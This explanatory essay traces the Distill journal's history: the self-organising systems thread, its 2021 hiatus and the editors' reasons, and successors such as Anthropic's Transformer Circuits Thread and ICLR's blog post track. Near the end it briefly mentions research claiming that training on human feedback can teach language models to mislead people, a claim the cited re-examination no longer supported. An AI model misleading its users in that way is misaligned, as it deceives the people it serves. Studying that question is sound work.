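Distill planned to try two threads and then reconsider the format. Besides Circuits, it ran a thread on self-organising systems, which opened in August 2020. In these systems, each cell in a grid follows the same learned rule and uses information only from its neighbours, but together the cells grow into a picture or settle on the same label for the digit they form. Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google researcher whose early work on image networks the Clarity team had built on, led the thread with two Google colleagues and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University.

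The Differentiable Self-organizing Systems thread was smaller, with four articles, but it involved an expert from another field more closely. Levin co-wrote all four, while Nolan and Hawes had only commented on a finished study in the Circuits thread. Mordvintsev, Levin and two Google colleagues wrote nearly everything in their thread, just as the Clarity team did in the Circuits thread.

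## The July 2021 hiatus and what followed

On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus and warned that they might extend it indefinitely. The announcement carried the whole editorial team's byline, but Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted it. Papers under review would go ahead, existing threads could add articles, and the editors might still publish commentary in limited cases. Other authors could use Distill's open-source template to publish articles themselves, or submit them to a venue such as VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI.

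The journal never reopened. On Distill's front page, the editors now write of it in the past tense and call the hiatus indefinite.

Olah had left OpenAI seven months before the announcement and was helping to build Anthropic. The editors did not mention this. They thanked people who had helped them struggle with the decision "over the last few years", so their doubts must have begun before he changed jobs.

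### The reasons the editors gave

The founders had believed that a journal would win institutional credit for unusual articles, and that more people would then write them. The editors no longer believed either claim. They now thought liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones did not, even if it appeared in a journal. They also thought the lack of a venue was a smaller obstacle than the effort these articles took and the shortage of people with both the scientific and design skills to make them.

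Olah made the same two points in his 80,000 Hours interview. It came out in August 2021, but he probably recorded it before the announcement, since the host asked him whether Distill would shut down. Olah said a journal's approval made a big difference only to a pretty small group of institutions in the middle.

Olah gave the example of a tutorial that takes five times as much work as a typical paper. Even if a university gave it the same credit as a paper, which is what Distill was founded to achieve, the author would earn only a fifth as much credit per hour. The university would have to count it as five papers to make it worthwhile as a career move. He concluded that people wrote such articles because they felt a strong need to, and that no realistic career incentive would lead to many more.

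The editors also argued that being a journal got in the way of mentoring. They usually first saw an article after its author had made the basic decisions, when it was too late for advice. As a journal, they couldn't work only with authors who shared their interests, or take only as many as they could mentor well. The 2018 reform had reduced the conflict between mentoring authors and judging them, but hadn't removed it.

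Co-authorship would have been a fair reward for an editor who spent tens of hours on someone else's article. But a co-author can't judge the article independently, and even if another editor made the decision, critics could still object that the journal had published another paper by one of its editors. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had not appreciated how political running a journal could get. In the announcement, the editors reasoned that a structure that made a public good look like corruption was probably flawed.

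Several volunteers had burned out, so the editors thought the journal's design was partly responsible. They blamed conflicting goals, such as writing for the journal while keeping it independent, and goals nobody could reach. Improving an early submission could take an editor as much work as writing a short article, and the editors never settled how much help they should give an author. This left them constantly feeling that they were falling short. By 2021 their reviews had become much slower and more like an ordinary journal's, and they were unsure that the process was still worth the authors' time.

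Distill's editors considered finding new people to run the journal but decided against it. They thought much of its value lay in a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" that they felt protective of, and they would rather preserve the journal as it was than dilute it with weaker editing. They also feared that a half-hearted Distill would discourage others from starting something similar and would serve as a model for journals when its own editors no longer believed in it.

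### How well the argument holds up

The editors relied almost entirely on their own experience. They did not survey authors or cite any hiring or promotion decisions. This matters little for their claim about effort, because they had worked closely on the articles for years and knew how much effort each had taken. Their claim about institutions is weaker, because Distill's two founders had done their research at Google and OpenAI, flexible employers of the kind that would reward good work in any format. A young academic at a more traditional university might have known better whether a Distill paper helped a career.

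Olah's history also complicates the claim. He won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He told 80,000 Hours that the money probably mattered less than the validation, because adults who had not supported his plans began to support them once an outside organisation had done so. A journal's approval might similarly help an author persuade a supervisor or family that the work is serious, even if it never influences a promotion committee. The editors did not discuss this benefit.

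The editors' fear of discouraging successors is hard to reconcile with their refusal to hand Distill to new editors. If the journal was keeping others out, a one-year pause was an odd remedy, because anyone planning a rival had to wonder whether Distill would come back. The editors' attachment to its original character is understandable, but it does not show that new editors would have run it badly.

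The editors may have been wrong to fear that Distill's existence was holding others back. If it had been the main obstacle, someone should have filled the gap after the hiatus, but nearly four years later Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, still described Distill as having no successor. This is consistent with the editors' other explanation, that the work is too hard. Oderinwale notes that each article had needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist.

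### The case for self-publication

The editors thought it would be better to publish most papers without a journal, either on one-off websites or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv", an interactive counterpart to the preprint server arXiv.

The editors accepted that journal review could catch errors, save readers time and give feedback to junior researchers who had no other source of it. But they doubted that it did these things efficiently. A few papers, such as those about COVID, could mislead the public if they were wrong, but thousands of others were read by only a handful of researchers, the same people journals asked to review them. The editors wanted to save reviewing effort for important or controversial papers, as they had done in their 2019 discussion of adversarial examples.

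They also thought informal review had better incentives. In a journal, the author has the most at stake but the least control, and the editor and the often overworked reviewers have little reason to hurry. An author who asks colleagues for comments can organise this quickly, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper.

This works well for a researcher with knowledgeable colleagues. For people without such colleagues, the editors said only that they suspected journals were not very good at helping junior researchers either, and that they wanted to free up energy to help them in other ways.

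Self-publication could also leave collaborators from different institutions without a neutral place to publish. Distill's guide for authors had presented the journal as such a place, because outside contributors might get less credit for work on someone's personal website. The editors now thought a separate website for each article would be enough. The researcher David Ha and his collaborators had already published their article "World Models" this way, using Distill's template and GitHub's web hosting.

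### Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah was soon publishing this way himself. On 22 December 2021 his new company, Anthropic, released *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the first paper in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Transformers are the type of neural network used in modern language models, and the team wanted to do for them what the Circuits thread had begun to do for image networks. On the new thread's home page, the team explains that it would previously have submitted the work to Distill, and was now following Ha's example.

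The new thread kept Distill's interactive diagrams and its mix of long papers and short notes. Shan Carter, Distill's other founder, has also written for the thread. When two long papers on tracing a language model's computations came out in March 2025, Willison (2025) was delighted that they were web pages with interactive diagrams instead of PDFs.

The short notes present even less finished work than the original Circuits articles did. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Some were minor points that the researchers never expected to turn into a paper. *Circuits Updates* (2026), published that June, opens with the same request and includes a study from the company's fellowship programme.

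Outsiders have sometimes taken part. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) lists both Harvard and Anthropic as affiliations, and the home page allows for collaborations with other institutions. But the thread has no independent editor who can reject a paper, and the company that hosts it has a commercial interest in its own reputation. Kent Anderson's old complaint that Distill was a house journal would fit the thread much better, though Anthropic openly presents it as its own team's project.

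Independent reviewers would be hard to find in any case. In April 2024 the team guessed that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside networks, had about 50 full-time positions. The team had 17 members at the time, so roughly a third of the obvious reviewers worked for the publisher.

Papers in the thread have contained mistakes. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Olah wrote that a bug in his own software library had led the team to misunderstand some components in the thread's first paper called induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern by looking back to an earlier occurrence of it. He did not think the error affected the team's general understanding of them, and said he planned to correct the paper. An outside reviewer might also have missed a bug in a supporting library, but Distill's public issue threads would at least have given readers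 a place to report it.

Anthropic has replaced some of what review provides by asking outsiders to check its work. Adam Scherlis and Tom Lieberum replicated results from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) and wrote comments to appear with the paper. Other researchers have checked Anthropic's methods after publication. For example, the AI company Goodfire tested one of the 2025 methods in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which it published on its own website.

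The most ambitious attempt was a July 2026 paper on a language model's "global workspace". The researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and use for flexible reasoning, while routine processing happens elsewhere. They compared this with a theory that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

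Anthropic invited three sets of commentators, including two neuroscientists who had helped develop that theory. Their responses appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with the team before publication, and the paper changed as a result:

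- They objected that the paper had not shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing way in which information enters human awareness. New analyses then found that the model's early layers represent ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, while later layers quickly settle on one interpretation.
- The paper's estimate of about 25 active concepts looked far too high beside the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 were facets of the same idea, and that the model held around six coherent ideas in total.

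This is close to what Distill's editors had hoped reviewers would do for an important paper. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of the findings on a different, open-weights model. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication. Dehaene and Naccache, who called the finding a landmark in consciousness research, had an obvious interest in a result that extended their own theory to machines. Nanda had once worked on the thread. Still, the commentators' criticisms were specific enough to lead to new experiments, which is more than many ordinary reviews achieve.

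### A conference that publishes blog posts

Most authors don't have a company like Anthropic behind them. To help them, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, has run a track for blog posts every year since 2022. Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues proposed the track in *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*. They observed that most scientific blogs with a large audience belonged to established researchers or to companies with teams of designers and writers. Someone with one good post to write had little chance of finding readers.

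Bubeck and colleagues expected a conference's stamp of approval to bring blog posts wider recognition, a belief that Distill's editors had given up. They blamed Distill's limited adoption partly on its lack of a big conference. But they also dealt with Olah's problem of effort by explicitly rejecting Distill's standard of 100 or more hours per article and asking for clear writing in a simple text format, with no need for elaborate interactive graphics. Ordinary credit is enough to make a post worthwhile if it takes no longer to write than a paper.

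The track's peer review, unlike Distill's, is meant to hide the authors' identities. Under the 2026 rules in ICLR's *A more open process*, authors submit an anonymous post through GitHub, where software turns it into a web page. Reviewers read the page and post their reviews on OpenReview, a website that many conferences use. They promise not to search the file history for names. The organisers admit that the process is not fully anonymous, but consider it no worse than reviewing a paper that its authors have already put online.

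The rules on conflicts of interest have loosened. The founders wanted to bar authors from writing about their own work or their institution's. ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 requires authors to declare a conflict, and asks reviewers to judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. Authors still may not use a post to advertise their past publications. The range of topics has also grown. In 2022, ICLR asked only for posts about papers it had already published, while the 2026 call also invited new interpretations of existing ideas and accounts of research that did not work.

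The organisers rejected Distill's production standards but kept some of its design. Authors start from a sample file named after Distill and choose a page layout called "distill". Interactive figures are optional.

Several of the posts that ICLR (2026) accepted would have suited Distill. Clara Meister wrote a "missing manual" for UnigramLM, a method for splitting text into the pieces that language models process, because she could find no clean and explicit derivation of it, which is a simple example of research debt. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined a paper that ICLR's reviewers had accepted the year before, which argued that training on human feedback can unintentionally teach language models to mislead people. They found major bugs in the paper's code, fixed them for one experiment and no longer saw evidence for the original claim.

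The track remains a small part of the conference. The fact sheet from ICLR (2026) lists 58 blog post posters, while the main conference had 19,525 valid submissions that year, according to the retrospective by ICLR (2026) on its review process. Still, 58 is nearly five times the number of papers Distill published in its first two years. Lower demands on authors probably explain much of the difference. The organisers have offered no figures on how much credit employers give the posts.

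### Making the articles cheaper

Anthropic can pay people to make elaborate articles, and ICLR asks for simpler ones. Oderinwale suggested making elaborate articles cheaper to produce. Authors could reuse diagrams and interactive components from earlier articles, and a shared publisher could register permanent identifiers for small projects that can't afford to register their own. Oderinwale also wanted readers to help improve explanations, but acknowledged that a comment box isn't enough. Most papers on alphaXiv, a site where anyone can discuss research papers, have no comments.

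Language models could reduce the work further. *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments* (2026), a study of small graphics and other visual additions to the text of papers, also attributes Distill's end to the human effort the journal required. The researchers added such graphics to their own manuscript and found the process slow. In their tests, language models could help write the code when given specific, well-structured instructions, but the researchers still had to decide whether a graphic was worth adding and what it should show.
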